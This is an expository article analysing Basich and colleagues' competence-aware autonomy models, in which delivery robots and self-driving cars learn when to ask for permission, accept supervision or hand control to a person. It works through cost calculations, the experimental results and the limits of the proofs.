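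A car that stops in place may be unsafe and can block other people. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025), Mijares Torres reported that videos showed several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The rule for verified autonomy leaves out such effects because it returns the robot to the same situation after a refusal, as though no traffic had built up in the meantime.

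### Asking again after a refusal

The same rule makes repeated requests look better than they are. If the person approves each request independently with probability p, the robot needs 1/p requests on average to get a yes. At p = 0.5, that is an average of two requests, including one refusal.

Basich and colleagues' driving experiment provides prices for working out what this costs. A request costs 2, a refusal adds 3, and having the person drive costs 10. The calculation that follows is arithmetic from their model, not a result they published. Asking until the person approves takes 1/p requests and brings 1/p − 1 refusals, so the expected cost is

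$$\frac{2}{p} + 3\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = \frac{5}{p} - 3$$

This is less than 10 when p is greater than 5/13, or about 0.385. In the experiment, the robot initially estimates p to be 0.5, which gives a cost of 7, so asking appears to have a lower cost than handing over.

The sum leaves out the cost of the action. If that cost applies only once, when somebody carries out the action, it is the same on both sides and the threshold stays at 0.385. If it applies at every request, the threshold rises to 0.43 for an action that costs 1 and to 0.65 for one that costs 10. With the cost of 10, handing over looks better from the start than asking.

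Now suppose the person is consistent, like the one who approves light doors and refuses heavy ones, and the robot doesn't record whether a door is light or heavy. The person says yes at a share p of all doors, but at any one door they give the same answer however often the robot asks. If the robot asks at all, its best plan is to ask once and hand over after a no, which has an expected cost of 2 + (1 − p)(3 + 10), or 15 − 13p.

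| Share of doors where the person approves | Predicted cost of asking until approved | Cost of asking once, then handing over | Cost of handing over at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.385 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 12.4 | 10 |

Both ways of asking become worthwhile at the same value of p, so assuming independent answers doesn't distort the decision to make the first request, but it does cause errors after the first refusal. At p = 0.5, the planner predicts a total cost of 7 and has the robot ask again. The robot gets through a light door at a cost of 2, but at a heavy door every request is refused at a cost of 5 and the robot never gets through. In Basich and colleagues' simulations, most of the simulated people sometimes answer at random, so a robot that keeps asking eventually gets a yes.

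One reply is that the robot learns. Each refusal lowers its estimate of p, and once the estimate falls below 0.385, the robot hands over. This works well when the robot has little experience. Suppose it estimates p by counting answers and starts as though it had already seen one yes and one no. A single refusal lowers the estimate to one in three, and the robot stops asking.

An experienced robot learns more slowly. After 20 approvals in 40 requests, it needs 13 refusals in a row, at a total cost of 65, to bring its estimate below the threshold. The lower estimate applies to every closed door, so the robot also hands over at the light doors, where the person would have said yes. Repeated requests also distort the count. If the robot asks once at each light door and three times at each heavy one, it gets one yes in every four answers, although the person approves half the doors. Basich and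 colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the truth assumes that the answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but three answers about the same heavy door are not independent.

Recording the refusal in the state would deal with this. If the state marked that the person had just refused this action here, the robot could learn that p is 0.5 before the first request and close to zero after a refusal. The planner would then choose to ask once and hand over if refused, without lowering its estimate for the next door. Basich and colleagues seem to want something similar in their driving experiment, where a car that is refused has to select a different action. But their transition rule doesn't record which action the person refused.

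The state does include the last level, which helps a little. When a robot arrives in the hall under supervision and is then refused, its state changes from ⟨hall, l₂⟩ to ⟨hall, l₁⟩, and λ can differ between the two. But a robot that had permission for its previous move also arrives in ⟨hall, l₁⟩, before it has been refused, so the model represents both robots with the same state.

A single marker doubles the number of states, and separate markers for five actions multiply it by 32. The designer also has to decide when a marker should expire. Someone who refuses because the door is heavy will refuse again in a minute, but someone who refuses because a colleague is standing behind it may agree once the colleague moves.

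## A delivery robot at doors and crosswalks

In 2020, Basich and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated robot that carries packages around a university campus. The robot starts in one room and has to reach another, which may be in a different building. It knows the map and keeps clear of trees, walls and roads, but it has to learn how a simulated person will respond at the two kinds of obstacle, crosswalks and doors.

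The robot's model includes whether a crosswalk has no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic, but not its visibility, which also varies between crosswalks. Doors are blue, green or red. The robot can see the colour, but each colour means something different in each building, and the robot doesn't know the meanings beforehand. For example, the person might let it open green doors in the library but not in the chemistry building.

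The robot can use location to make up for part of what its model leaves out. If the person keeps refusing at one crosswalk and approving at another with the same traffic, the robot can learn to treat the two differently without knowing that the first is on a blind corner. It may then detour via a parking lot to avoid that crosswalk.

The robot starts with only two levels of autonomy at every door and crosswalk, no autonomy and verified autonomy. Everywhere else it may act unsupervised. On its first delivery, it therefore travels between obstacles without supervision, and at each obstacle it either asks for permission or has the person take over.

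### Asking for a wider set of levels

The robot can gain further levels of autonomy through what Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. It has to explore, meaning try levels that don't look best, because it has no data on how the person behaves at a level it has never used. But it has to get the person's permission before trying a new level, because otherwise it might cross a busy street with nobody watching.

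Basich and colleagues set out the procedure in 2022. For a given action in a given state, the robot considers the levels it may already use and their neighbours in the order of levels. It draws one of these at random, with lower-cost levels more likely. If it may already use that level, nothing changes. Otherwise it asks the person, and a yes adds the level to κ, the set of permitted levels. The probability of drawing level l is

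$$P(l) = \frac{e^{-q(l)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{-q(l')}}$$

where q(l) is the expected total cost of acting once at level l and then continuing in the cheapest way, and the sum covers all the levels in the draw.

Suppose the robot reaches the laboratory door with two levels in κ, no autonomy and verified autonomy. It knows nothing about this person, so it assumes that they object half the time. The expected costs are 4.0 minutes for no autonomy, 5.2 for verified autonomy and 4.2 for supervision. The robot draws supervision 39% of the time, although no autonomy, which means calling the person, has a slightly lower expected cost. If the person agrees to supervise, the robot can find out that they object only three times in ten, which makes supervision the best level. Unsupervised autonomy isn't in the draw because it is two steps away from verified autonomy. At a door where the robot might eventually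 act alone, it would first have to get permission for supervision.

The probabilities this formula gives depend heavily on the unit of cost. If the designer counts seconds instead of minutes, the gap of 0.2 between supervision and calling the person becomes 12, and the robot draws supervision about six times in a million. In their 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues used a variant that avoids this problem. It replaces the negative costs with scores between 0 and 1. A level's score rises whenever the robot passes it over and returns to 0 when the robot draws it. With three levels to draw from, each has at least a 15% chance.

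### What the proofs guarantee

Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if κ contains no level that the person would forbid. They proved that a system that starts out level-safe stays level-safe under gated exploration. This holds because κ gains a level only when the person approves it, and by definition the person never approves a level they would forbid.

This guarantee covers only what the robot is permitted to do, so it does not rule out accidents. If the person wrongly believes the robot can handle a blind corner, a robot that crosses there alone is still level-safe.

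The definition of what the person would permit is also broad, since it includes every level they would agree to with any probability above zero. Suppose the person means to refuse unsupervised crossing at some crosswalk but has a 1% chance of saying yes by mistake to each request. After a hundred requests, the chance of at least one yes is 63%, and gated exploration has no step for withdrawing a permission. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) does suggest withdrawing permissions in one case, when somebody has modified the robot. The robot could then return to a lower level in every state that the change affects and get the person's feedback again before moving up.

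The proof also doesn't cover permissions that the robot extends to other places. If the person lets the robot open one green door alone and it then allows itself the same level of autonomy at every green door in the building, it may gain a permission that the person would have refused at one of them. Basich and colleagues restrict this kind of generalisation in their driving experiment, where mistakes are more dangerous.

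The second guarantee is that the robot becomes level-optimal, which means that it uses the best level in every state. It has three main conditions:

1. The robot keeps trying every action in every state, however long it runs.
2. The person's responses come from a fixed probability distribution.
3. A chain of neighbouring levels, all of which the person would permit, leads from the starting κ to the best level.

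Under the first two conditions, the robot's estimates approach the person's true response probabilities, just as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses approaches the coin's true probability of heads. Eventually, one more answer from the person has almost no expected value, because it is very unlikely to change which level looks best. The robot then stops exploring and uses the level with the lowest expected cost. The third condition ensures that the robot can reach that level before it stops exploring. The robot's initial estimates don't affect the end result, though they can affect how long learning takes.

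The second condition is unlikely to hold at first, because people change their responses as they see what a robot can do. Basich and colleagues argue that the responses will settle as long as the robot's abilities stay the same, and that early mistakes then won't matter in the long run. They suggest speeding this up by letting the person watch the robot during a training phase, or by publishing standard criteria for when to approve or override.

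The third condition can fail in two ways. One is a gap in the chain of autonomy levels. A person might be happy for the robot to open a door alone but refuse to stand and watch it. From verified autonomy, the robot can ask only for supervision. The person refuses, so the robot never gets to ask to open the door alone, even though that would be better for both.

The other is that the person may forbid the best level. Under the 2020 rule, nobody can override an unsupervised robot, so the unsupervised level can have the lowest expected cost in the model even at a door the person would never let the robot open alone. The theorem doesn't cover such a door, and the robot can only use the level with the lowest expected cost among those the person permits. Basich and colleagues generally expect the best level to be the highest one the person permits, but their definition of competence doesn't ensure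 this.

### How much to permit at the start

The two guarantees favour different starting profiles. Permitting every level makes each best level reachable but may break level-safety from the start. If κ permits only the no-autonomy level, the robot is very likely to be level-safe, but it needs three further permissions at each obstacle before it can act alone, and a person who always refuses one of them keeps it at the level it has reached.

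Basich and colleagues propose a compromise in which the limits on autonomy depend on how serious a failure would be. A car would start with tight limits near pedestrians, in poor visibility and at large intersections, and with looser ones on highways if early tests show that the risk is low. The campus robot follows the same pattern, with two levels of autonomy at obstacles and unsupervised autonomy elsewhere. At an obstacle, it needs two permissions before it can act alone.

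### The same delivery every time

In the first campus experiment, the robot made the same delivery over and over, with a fixed start and destination. Basich and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and averaged the results. They reported the percentage of actions that the robot took at each level:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
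| Supervised | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

An episode is one delivery. In the first episode, more than half of the robot's actions involved the person, mostly because the robot asked for permission. By episode 150, the robot had stopped asking for permission, and only one action in eight involved the person, who performed it for the robot. The robot's expected cost rose sharply in the first few episodes, then fell steadily until it levelled off.

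At episode 25, half of the actions were supervised, and the unsupervised share was lower than at the start. Basich and colleagues don't discuss this drop. One possible reason is that the robot was trying supervision in places where it could already act alone, since supervision is the only level next to unsupervised autonomy. It may also have been taking a route with more obstacles.

They explain that the two middle levels disappeared because the help brought too little benefit in this task to justify using it, but they don't expect the same in every domain. The laboratory door shows how the middle levels can disappear if the robot may now also open that door alone when the person agrees. With a person who never objects, getting through takes 1.1 minutes unsupervised, 2.2 under supervision and 3.3 if the robot asks first. With a person who always objects and also forbids unsupervised autonomy,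 calling them takes 4 minutes, supervision takes 6 and asking never works. In both cases, one of the two extreme levels is best. The middle levels are more useful when the robot can't predict the answer or when a rule keeps it from ever acting alone. As the robot learns which obstacles the person objects to, it can predict more of the answers.

By episode 150, the robot used the best level in almost 100% of the reachable states, those its current policy could lead to. The figure was about 90% both for all the states it had visited and for the whole map. These two figures stopped rising because the robot had found a good route and no longer went anywhere else. For example, it might have asked once or twice at a side door in the early episodes and never gone back, so its estimate for that door stayed poor.

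This breaks the theorem's first condition but does no harm as long as the delivery stays the same. It would matter if somebody closed the usual route or gave the robot a new destination, because the robot would have to rely on what it had learned in those first few visits.

### A different delivery every time

In the second experiment, Basich and colleagues picked each delivery's start and destination at random from a set of rooms across the campus. The robot visited any one door less often, but it kept returning to every part of the map. After 150 deliveries, it used the best level in about 95% of all states, roughly five percentage points more than in the first experiment, with a similar number of responses from the person. By 450 deliveries, it was close to 100%. It could then perform a delivery it had never made before almost optimally on its first attempt.

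The robot learns more from random routes than from a fixed one because its questions are more likely to concern doors it knows little about. On a fixed route, the person may answer the same question about the same door many times, and most of those answers change nothing. Random routes yield fewer answers about each place, however, so the robot depends more on generalising to similar places, such as other green doors in the same building.

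The robot needed about 275 signals from the person to get close to 100% of reachable states on the fixed delivery, and about 375 to get close to 100% of the whole map on random ones. That is an average of 1.8 signals per delivery over the 150 fixed deliveries and 0.8 over the 450 random ones. Most signals came early. Over the last 300 random deliveries, the person gave roughly 100 signals, or one every three deliveries.

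Approvals, refusals and overrides train the robot without extra work for the person, because they come from help that the robot needed for the delivery anyway. Basich and colleagues say that training requires no extra work at all, but the requests for new levels of autonomy are a further demand on the person, and the paper doesn't count them separately.

A percentage for the whole map can also make a robot look better than it is. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) used a similar campus, where the robot was at the best level in about 93% of states before it had learned anything. Most places had no obstacle, so the robot could act alone there. Everything it had to learn about doors and crosswalks was in the remaining 7%, so a difference of five percentage points on such a map can cover most of the obstacles.

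### Doors the robot cannot tell apart

The good 2020 results depend on the robot's model including features that explain the person's answers. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich and colleagues tested a robot that considered only the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open or closed. The simulated person also considered the visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. When this robot made the same delivery repeatedly, it used the best level of autonomy in fewer than 40% of the states it visited.

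They then gave a second robot a way to add missing features to its model. The robot looks for a situation where it has received at least 30 answers but still can't confidently predict the next one. From the features that its sensors record but its model lacks, it picks the one most closely related to the answers. It adds that feature only if doing so improves its predictions on a held-out quarter of the data. The test included decoy features. In one building, for example, a door's colour always matched its size, but only the size mattered to the person. The robot added only features that the person used.

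With random deliveries, this second robot reached nearly 100% over the whole map. With a fixed delivery, it never found the missing feature for crosswalks. Its route had only one crosswalk, where the visibility was always the same, so although the robot could extend its own model, it could not learn from its data that visibility mattered.

In the 2021 experiment, Basich and colleagues included a feature the robot couldn't sense, the number of pedestrians at a crosswalk. Over 200 random deliveries, the robot learned to use the time of day instead, because pedestrian numbers depended on it. It also found the three other missing features.

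A real robot, a small TurtleBot3, also used the method in a space with push doors and pull doors, of which it could open only the push doors. It first took the shortest route, which led to a pull door, and had to ask for help there. After it added the type of door to its model, it avoided that door but tried another pull door nearby, because it couldn't yet tell whether the person objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. The person refused, and the robot asked for help again. It then took a third route, longer than the first two, with only push doors.

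## A self-driving car behind a parked truck

Unlike the campus robot at a door, a car that is halfway around a parked truck, in the lane of oncoming traffic, cannot wait for as long as a person takes to answer. Basich and colleagues used this manoeuvre as the other test in their 2020 paper and returned to it in 2022 with a different list of autonomy levels.

### Permission before entering the lane, an override once in it

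In the 2020 version, a parked car or a slow tractor blocks the road. To get past, the self-driving car has to cross the centre line, and it may not see oncoming traffic until it has edged out. An oncoming vehicle that is too close to stop will hit it, but the driver of one further away may stop to let it through. The self-driving car can detect that the other vehicle has stopped, but it has to learn from the person that it may then go. Meanwhile, a vehicle behind may move into the space the self-driving car has left, blocking it from reversing.

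Basich and colleagues gave the car two permitted levels at each stage:

| Where the car is | Permitted levels at the start |
|---|---|
| Behind the obstruction | No autonomy, verified autonomy |
| In the oncoming lane | No autonomy, supervised autonomy |

Entering the lane is the dangerous decision, so the car must get explicit permission first. Under supervision, it would start moving out before the person could object. Waiting behind the truck for an answer takes time but is fairly safe, and the car is still there if the person refuses. The rule for verified autonomy, which returns the robot to the same situation after a refusal, is therefore nearly accurate in this case.

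The rule is wrong when the car is in the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in the two seconds a person might take to answer, so the situation after a refusal is worse than when the car requested approval. A refusal also leaves the car in the lane, whereas a person who overrides the car can drive it to safety.

The car can widen these sets through gated exploration, in which it asks the person before adding a neighbouring level. It needs two permissions before it can act unsupervised behind the obstruction, and one before it can do so in the oncoming lane. But in the oncoming lane the car may also ask to add verified autonomy, which neighbours the permitted levels but which its designers left out as unsafe there. The procedure cannot permanently exclude a level, so verified autonomy stays out only if the person refuses.

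Basich and colleagues also limited how far the car could generalise. If the person lets it edge out while an oncoming vehicle is far away, the car learns nothing about edging out when the vehicle is at another distance or the road is empty. But it may apply what it learned to other single-lane places on the map.

On average over ten runs, the car used the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 signals from the person, most of which came in the first 20 attempts. Learning from so few signals matters because a car may rarely meet this situation. At one blocked lane a week, 20 attempts would take about five months.

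The final plan used only unsupervised actions. As on the fixed campus delivery, level-optimality then stopped rising because the car had rarely or never visited the remaining 10% or so of states. Such gaps could matter more here than on the campus, where the robot chooses its own route, because another driver's mistake can put the car in a situation that its usual plan avoids.

### Three actions and a person with fixed rules

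In the 2022 version, a state records the car's position (0 to 4), the position of the oncoming vehicle (0 to 3, or unknown) and whether that vehicle has given way. That makes about fifty combinations. The car has three actions, each with a cost of 1:

- **Wait** keeps the car where it is. In the meantime, the oncoming vehicle may move, leave or give way.
- **Edge** reveals the oncoming traffic if the car can't yet see it. If it can, edging moves the car forward half the time.
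- **Go** always moves the car forward. If this puts it in the same position as an oncoming vehicle, they crash.

A vehicle that has given way stays stopped until the car has finished passing. Basich and colleagues give a crash "a very high cost" without stating a figure, but the exact value should make little difference to whether the car looks before it goes. Looking first takes one extra step, at a cost of 1. If a crash has a cost of 1,000, looking is worthwhile when going blind has more than a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash. If the cost is 100, the threshold is one in a hundred, which is still low for pulling out blind into traffic.

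The person in the experiment is a program with fixed rules, apart from some random noise:

| What the car can see | Wait | Edge | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| View blocked | Accepts | Accepts | Overrides |
| Nothing coming | Overrides | Overrides | Accepts |
| Vehicle coming, has not given way | Accepts | Overrides | Overrides |
| Vehicle has given way | Accepts | Overrides | Accepts |

The person also overrides the car whenever it waits after moving fully into the oncoming lane. Some of these overrides prevent a crash, while others respond to hesitation, such as waiting when the road is clear.

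The person accepts at least one action in almost every row of the table, so the car can usually complete the manoeuvre without an override. It edges out until it can see, waits for any oncoming vehicle to pass or give way, and then goes. The only exception is when the car is fully in the oncoming lane and facing a vehicle that has not given way. The person then overrides all three actions, so the car should hand over control.

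This version has three levels: no autonomy, supervised autonomy and unsupervised autonomy. At the start, the car may use the first two everywhere. With no autonomy, the person drives and always completes the manoeuvre, at a human cost of 10. Supervised autonomy has a human cost of 1 per action, and an override adds a penalty of 10. Unsupervised autonomy has no human cost.

As in the laboratory door example, supervision is not the best level when the person's response is predictable. Its cost is 1 where the car could act alone at cost 0, and 11 where the person could drive at cost 10. Basich and colleagues confirm that a car with perfect knowledge of this person would never use supervision. It is useful for learning, because it lets the car find out whether the person objects to an action without handing over the whole manoeuvre.

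The car needed slightly more than 100 signals to reach the best level in every reachable state, but again it did not do so in the whole state space. The average cost fell as level-optimality rose, and was close to its lowest value even though the car had not learned the best level everywhere.

Basich and colleagues attribute the slow learning to a stricter condition for permission. The program, rather than a simulated person, answered the car's requests for a new level. It granted unsupervised autonomy if the probability of an override was below 0.05, compared with 0.15 in their route-planning experiment. Suppose the car estimated this probability by counting, starting as though it had seen one override and one action without an override. It would then need 19 supervised actions in a row without an override to get below 0.05, but only 5 to get below 0.15. Basich and colleagues had defined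 competence by cost partly to avoid arbitrary thresholds, but this experiment uses a threshold in place of a person's permission.

The 100 signals are also hard to compare with the 60 in the 2020 version. All the signals in the 2022 experiment were overrides, so the count leaves out every action the person watched without intervening. The 2020 car also asked for permission, and its count could include approvals and refusals, which are less work than taking the wheel. The 2022 model penalizes a hundred overrides as much as having the driver perform the manoeuvre a hundred times.

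### How long a step lasts

Basich and colleagues dropped verified autonomy in 2022 because the car makes decisions from second to second, so asking before every action could be impractical or even dangerous.

In their patent application, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making*, Basich, Wray and colleagues (2021) describe a control system that may choose an action about ten times a second. They estimate that help from a remote operator might take 60 seconds, because the operator has to understand the situation before taking control. The system would reach 600 decision points in that time. Under verified autonomy, the car has to stop until permission comes, while under supervision it can keep moving.

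The levels of autonomy available for a manoeuvre can depend on how the planner divides it. In the 2022 route-planning experiment, overtaking an obstruction is a single action, and verified autonomy is one of the available levels. The car asks for approval once, while still behind the obstruction, and the answer covers the whole manoeuvre. When the planner divides overtaking into waiting, edging and going, asking separately for each step takes too long.

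Verified autonomy is therefore useful only if the situation stays much the same for longer than a person takes to answer. A closed door easily meets this condition, but a gap in traffic may not. Even if the car waits safely behind the truck, the gap that the person approved may close before the car moves. Permission to edge out stays valid for longer, because the car edges out to check whether the road is clear.

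Supervision also has a time limit, which the model leaves out. A supervisor has to notice the danger and take control before the crash, but under the transition rule an override always takes effect within the same step. If danger can develop faster than a person can react, supervision offers little protection, and the car has to act alone or hand over control earlier. A handover also takes time, and Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein modelled it separately.

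Short steps also make overrides harder to learn from. If a driver takes a second to react and the car makes ten decisions a second, the override arrives about ten decisions after the one that prompted it. The car then attributes the objection to the wrong action. A driver may also object to what the car seems about to do. The basic model assumes that each signal concerns the current state and action. In his dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), Basich proposes extending the learning method to signals prompted by what people expect the system to do next.

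The designer also has to adjust the costs to the length of a step. Suppose passing the truck takes five steps of one second each. Supervising all of them costs 5, while having the person drive costs 10. If the planner divides the same five seconds into fifty steps and still assigns a cost of 1 to each, supervision costs 50. The car would then hand over control even though the person's work had not changed.

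The threshold for permission has the same problem. If the person overrides 5% of steps, 77% of five-step manoeuvres finish without an override, but only 8% of fifty-step manoeuvres do. A designer who shortens the steps therefore has to lower both the penalty for supervision and the permitted override rate.

### A patent and a prototype

Nissan North America, Renault and the University of Massachusetts filed the patent application in October 2019. Its first claim covers a method in which a self-driving car detects its situation, selects an action, chooses a level of autonomy using an autonomy model and a feedback model, and performs the action at that level. Other claims cover planning across several levels by solving an extended SSP and updating the models from experience. The claims also cover checking that somebody is watching before the car acts under supervision. If that person overrides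 the car, it stops the action and switches to manual operation.

In the application's flowchart, Basich and colleagues also describe a different response to a refusal, in which the car switches to no autonomy when the person disapproves of an action, so it does not keep asking. But the application's transition rule still leaves the car in the same situation after a refusal, so the planner would not predict the handover.

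In April 2022 the application became a patent, *Introspective competence modeling for AV decision making* (Basich, Wray and colleagues, 2022). A patent lets its owners stop others from using an invention but does not require them to use it themselves, so the grant is not evidence that any Nissan or Renault car on the road plans this way.

The published evidence from a real car is limited. The 2020 paper mentions integrating the model with a prototype, but leaves real-world experiments with people to future work. In 2022, Basich and colleagues reported a preliminary analysis of overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype. The car either drove under supervision or gave the driver full control. Drivers overrode the car by braking or accelerating while it was driving. The analysis correlated three types of override with eleven features that the car's model used. These features might describe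 the road or the traffic, but the published table only numbers them.

The two drivers responded alike in some cases but not in others. The fourth feature had a correlation of 0.375 with one driver's overrides of the first type and 0.384 with the other's. The third feature had a correlation of 0.267 with the first driver's overrides of the second type, but −0.197 with the second driver's. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everybody, which is a reason for a car to learn how its own driver responds. The data support this only tentatively, because they come from two people and the paper doesn't give the number of overrides.

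They also conclude that the model probably lacked some features that mattered to the drivers because, they say, no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction. But their table includes correlations of −0.549 and −0.410, both for the second driver. Even the stronger of these accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override, so no single feature comes close to predicting what the driver will do.

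But weak correlations with single features don't show that a feature is missing. Suppose a driver overrides the car only when it is dark, it is raining and another vehicle is close behind. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, each has a correlation of only 0.38 with the overrides. A model that included all three could still predict every override. A better test would measure how accurately the car's feedback profile, which can combine features, predicts overrides outside its training data.

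Missing features are a plausible problem in this manoeuvre. For example, a driver with a queue of traffic behind may feel pressed to take over from a car that is waiting safely. Basich and colleagues let the simulated car add missing features to its state. With each of three simulated people, it then needed fewer than 50 signals to reach the point where it used the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the states it visited.

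## Driving routes through Amherst: putting a price on the human's effort

A car behind a parked truck can only decide how much help to use. On a longer trip, it can also avoid places where it would need help, although the drive may take longer. Basich and colleagues studied this choice in the other experiment of their 2022 paper, in which a simulated self-driving car plans routes through Amherst, Massachusetts. How far the car should go out of its way depends on how heavily the designer weights the person's effort.

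### The map and the prices

The map is a graph based on real locations, with intersections as nodes and roads as links. At an intersection, the state includes the car's heading, the number of other vehicles (0 to 4), and whether there are pedestrians or anything blocking the view. On a road, it includes the direction of travel, the number of lanes and whether an obstruction blocks the car's lane. The car has the probability of each condition at each place in advance, but it detects the actual conditions only when it arrives.

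At an intersection, the car can go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn, each at a cost of 10, or wait at a cost of 1. The four manoeuvres always succeed. On a road, it can continue or overtake, each at a cost of 1. Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the number of lanes.

If an obstruction blocks the road, continuing always fails. On a clear road, continuing takes the car to the far end with a probability proportional to the road's speed divided by its length. Otherwise the car stays on the same road, where an obstruction may appear. If the probability of reaching the end is 0.25 at each step and no obstruction appears, the road takes four steps on average and has an expected cost of 4. Longer or slower roads therefore have a higher expected cost, even though every step has the same cost.

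The car has the four standard levels of autonomy, with these prices:

| Level | Human cost of each action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | None |
| Verified | 2 | 3 if the person refuses |
| Supervised | 1 | 10 if the person overrides |
| Unsupervised | 0 | None, because nobody overrides |

If all these costs count equally, one handover costs as much as ten extra steps on the road or one extra intersection. A detour that avoids a single handover is worthwhile if it adds fewer than ten steps and no intersections. A detour that adds an intersection and saves no steps on the road is worthwhile only if it avoids more than one handover on average.

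At the start, the car may use any level of autonomy on a clear road, and any level except unsupervised autonomy at intersections and behind obstructions. It has no data about the person yet, so its model treats each possible response as equally likely.

### A person who sometimes answers at random

A program with fixed rules again simulates the person. The simulated person objects to overtaking on a single-lane road. They object to a right turn only if the view is blocked and there are pedestrians and at least one other vehicle at the intersection. They object to the other three manoeuvres if the view is blocked and there are pedestrians or more than one other vehicle. If the view is clear, they object to these manoeuvres when there are both pedestrians and more than two other vehicles.

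Pedestrians, view and traffic can combine in 20 ways at an intersection. Under these rules, the person objects to a right turn in 4 of them and to each other manoeuvre in 10. The 20 combinations aren't equally likely, but a route with more right turns will tend to need less help.

Real people don't follow their own rules perfectly, so Basich and colleagues define a measure of consistency. A person is ε-consistent if, in every situation, they give the response that their rules call for with probability at least ε. In the simulation, the person follows the rules with probability ε and otherwise picks at random from the responses available at that level. Verified and supervised autonomy each have two possible responses, so half of the random picks agree with the rules by luck. A person with a consistency of 0.8 therefore gives the right response 90% of the time:

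| Consistency | Chance of objecting where the rules accept | Chance of objecting where the rules object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Consistency measures only whether people follow their own rules, so someone who takes over at every green light would be perfectly consistent even though the rule isn't sensible.

Basich and colleagues tested people with fixed consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A fourth person's consistency started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 after each trip, to represent someone getting to know the car.

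### Fewer signals and different routes

In the main test, each trip had a random start and destination so that the car could visit the whole map. The car eventually used the best level of autonomy in every state it could reach with each of the four people. It needed roughly twice as many signals with the person at 0.8 as with the others.

One likely reason is that the car could gain unsupervised autonomy only where the chance of an override was below 15%. Where the rules accept a manoeuvre, the person at 0.8 overrides it 10% of the time and the person at 0.9 only 5%. The car needs more data to establish that the rate is below 15% when the true rate is 10% than when it is 5%.

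The car learned about as fast with the fourth person as with those at 0.9 and 1.0. Basich and colleagues conclude that a car can learn efficiently from somebody who understands it poorly at first, if that person improves at a steady rate. But this person responds at random during only the first four trips and is perfectly consistent from the fifth on. Somebody who took months to get used to the car would be a harder test.

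Basich and colleagues also examined one fixed trip, from node 12 to node 7, with the person at 0.9. After fewer than 40 signals, the car had reduced its expected cost and its average cost over 100 simulated trips. It did much better than a planner that uses only the domain model and so chooses its route as though it would never need help. The person supervises that planner all the way and overrides it when necessary.

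Some of this advantage doesn't depend on learning. The planner that ignores its competence needs supervision at every step, at a cost of 1 per step, while the competence-aware car is allowed to drive alone on clear roads from the start. Learning about the person saves the car little if it keeps to the same route. With a perfectly consistent person, learning lets the car replace supervision (cost 1) with driving alone (cost 0), and an override (total cost 11) with a handover (cost 10), saving 1 per action in both cases. Any larger saving has to come from taking a different route.

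Basich and colleagues compared the first and the hundredth trip on four fixed routes and found that the car learned to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. These areas include downtown Amherst and the University of Massachusetts campus. The car can't always avoid them, since node 7, the destination of the fixed trip, is in the university area. It avoids them because the person objects there. The domain model makes their intersections no harder than any others, since every manoeuvre succeeds.

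Over 100 random trips, the competence-aware car also received far fewer signals than the planner that ignores its competence, for which the number of signals kept growing in proportion to the number of trips. Basich and colleagues use the number of signals to measure the burden on the person, but it leaves out the driving the person does after the car hands over control, since that involves no refusals or overrides. Average cost is a better measure because each handover adds 10 to the cost.

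Two other simulated people objected for reasons the car's state left out. The first, called "Cautious", refused to let the car do anything on snowy nights and took over at intersections on rainy nights. The second, "Conscientious", took over when the car was holding up a vehicle behind it. A car that could add missing features to its state reached the best level of autonomy in all the states it visited on each trip, and needed far fewer signals than a car that could not. It added only features that the person used.

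Weather doesn't affect the car in this simulation, yet on a snowy night the car hands over control because of a danger the simulation doesn't include. A detour doesn't help, because the cautious person objects everywhere.

### The cost of one manoeuvre

The prices make it possible to compare the levels for a single manoeuvre. The calculations here are illustrations and leave out the cost of driving. Suppose the person objects with probability q, whether the car asks first or acts under supervision. If they refuse a request, the car hands over control and doesn't ask again. The expected costs are then:

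- **Handing over:** 10.
- **Asking first:** 2 for the request, plus 3 for the refusal and 10 for the handover if the person objects. This comes to 2 + 13q.
- **Supervision:** 1 for watching, plus 10 if the person overrides. This comes to 1 + 10q.
- **Acting alone:** 0.

| Chance of objection (q) | Handing over | Asking first | Supervision | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
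| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

Asking first is never the best choice, because its cost is always at least 1 higher than that of supervision. The 2022 transition rule makes it slightly worse, since a person who has approved a manoeuvre can also override it.

This result depends on the penalty for an override. A sudden takeover in traffic can be dangerous, so a designer might reasonably set the penalty at 20. The cost of supervision would then be 1 + 20q. If the car may not act alone, asking first would be the best choice for any q between about 0.14 and 0.62.

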